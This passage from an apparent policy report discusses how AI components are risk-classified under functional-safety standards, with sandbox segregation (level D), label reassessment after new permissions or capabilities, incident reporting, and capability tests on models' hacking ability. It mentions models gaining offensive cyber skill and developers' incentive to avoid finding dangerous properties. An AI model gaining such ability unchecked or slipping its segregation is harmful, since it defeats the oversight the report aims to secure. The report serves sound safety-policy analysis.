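| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI that changes how often a safety system has to act |
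| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | AI confined to a "sandbox" |

The levels depend on the AI's role in a particular installation, not on how its seller describes it. A coding assistant that is not high-risk under the AI Act would be at level B if an engineer used it to write safety software. A hidden tendency to produce insecure code could matter a great deal there. Level C covers equipment like the polishers at Three Mile Island, which were not meant to protect anyone but could force the safety systems to act.

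The report combines the level with a technology class. Engineers can develop and review Class I AI under existing safety standards, while Class II needs extra methods. The report identifies no methods that reduce the risk of Class III AI enough, so it offers no route to using such AI at levels A to C. At level D, it treats existing ways of reducing risk as sufficient for all three classes, even for a model that keeps learning while in use.

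A developer whose model falls into Class III therefore has a strong reason to claim level D. The claim is sound if the segregation is real, but the classification then depends entirely on the evidence of segregation, much as it does when engineers put a program in the US military's category 5.

A tool for refuelling ships with hydrogen shows how uncertain the line can be. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, built a system that estimates how fast hydrogen is leaking and forecasts where it will spread, so operators can act before the gas becomes flammable. They put the AI at level D because a separate, conventional system shuts down the refuelling if the concentration reaches the flammable limit, whatever the AI predicts.

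That is defensible, and they added checks on the AI's inputs and a monitor that alerts the operators. But the tool is meant to let operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and the technical report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. Suppose the shutdown fails once in 200 demands.

| Effect of the AI on operators | Shutdowns needed | Shutdown fails when needed |
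|---|---|---|
| None | 1 a year | Once in 200 years |
| They stop half of the leaks early | 1 every 2 years | Once in 400 years |
| They trust reassuring forecasts and act less often | 3 a year | Once in 67 years |

The shutdown system is equally reliable in every row, yet the accident rate varies sixfold. In this design, the AI and the shutdown system also use the same sensors, so a sensor that reads too low could both delay the shutdown and reassure operators who might otherwise have stepped in. Isolating the software does not remove that common-cause failure.

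TR 5469 only gives guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3 contains examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, says the draft also has an appendix on classifying AI tools. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

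The specification being drafted may directly affect components with low-risk labels. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote before a meeting of the drafting group that some people would rather not regulate AI below SIL 1 too strongly. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025), a mailing-list post, he described the group as moving towards basic management even at that level: recorded requirements, version control, and solid proof that the concept is valid. Those duties would be far less burdensome than a full SIL 1 process. This is one participant's account, and the final text may differ.

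### Relabelling when authority or ability changes

A rule requiring a system's risk label to be reviewed after certain changes would have applied to the update that made Claude Mythos Preview better at hacking. It would also apply when a company lets a coding assistant run commands it could previously only suggest. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues more generally that nobody can certify in advance what a system will do with a tool that does not yet exist, and it proposes evaluating systems continuously in real use.

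Reassessment helps only if analysts question their old assumptions, which Boeing did not do when it made MCAS more powerful.

Reassessing every change would be too expensive. If each of CrowdStrike's 10 to 12 daily content updates took one analyst a day to assess, the company would need 10 to 12 analysts working only on assessments. A workable rule would list the changes that require a component's label to be reassessed, such as new permissions, a new connection, a different group of users or a large gain on a capability test. Small fine-tunes would need only a short behavioural test.

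### Incident reports from low-labelled systems

Warnings preceded several of the accidents. Operators at Davis-Besse had faced a stuck relief valve 18 months before Three Mile Island, the orbiter's navigators had noticed that their thruster data looked wrong, and a Lion Air crew had survived an MCAS malfunction the day before the first crash. If companies had to report dangerous events regardless of how the component involved was labelled, regulators could learn which components were wrongly labelled low-risk. They could also use the reports to count failures, which they would need to do to compare the labels fairly.

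But in all three cases somebody already knew about the problem. A reporting rule would have helped only if someone had a duty to read the reports and the power to act. It would not have helped with CrowdStrike's file, since there had been no earlier signs of that fault.

A small team could read the reports. If 10,000 systems labelled low-risk each produced one report a year and a reviewer could read 20 a day, the work would take 500 days, or between two and three full-time staff. Investigating the worrying reports would take more time. For chatbots, reports of individual conversations would be unmanageable and intrusive, so reviewers would have to rely on totals like those OpenAI published.

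### Capability tests alongside use categories

Regulators could keep a list of uses and also test what general-purpose models can do. The tests would catch models that gain hacking ability while their stated purpose stays the same. They would not have caught the problems with the orbiter or the Cambrian line, where no component had a surprising ability. They would probably also miss the fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning made those models more likely to cause harm without making them more capable of it.

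Running a test can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on the UK's hardest simulated network cost roughly $2,000 in total. But building such a network takes months, and the AI Security Institute will need a harder one because models now solve this one every time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability labels also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties if strict rules apply only once they find one. They would base the rules on the company instead, for example on whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company above that threshold would have duties whatever it found in testing, and these could cover its internal work, including the isolation of its test environments. Regulators would also find spending easier to track than a model's abilities. But a spending threshold would leave out a small company that fine-tunes someone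 else's model and gives it access to customers' servers, so that company's product would still need a label based on the harm its failure could cause.
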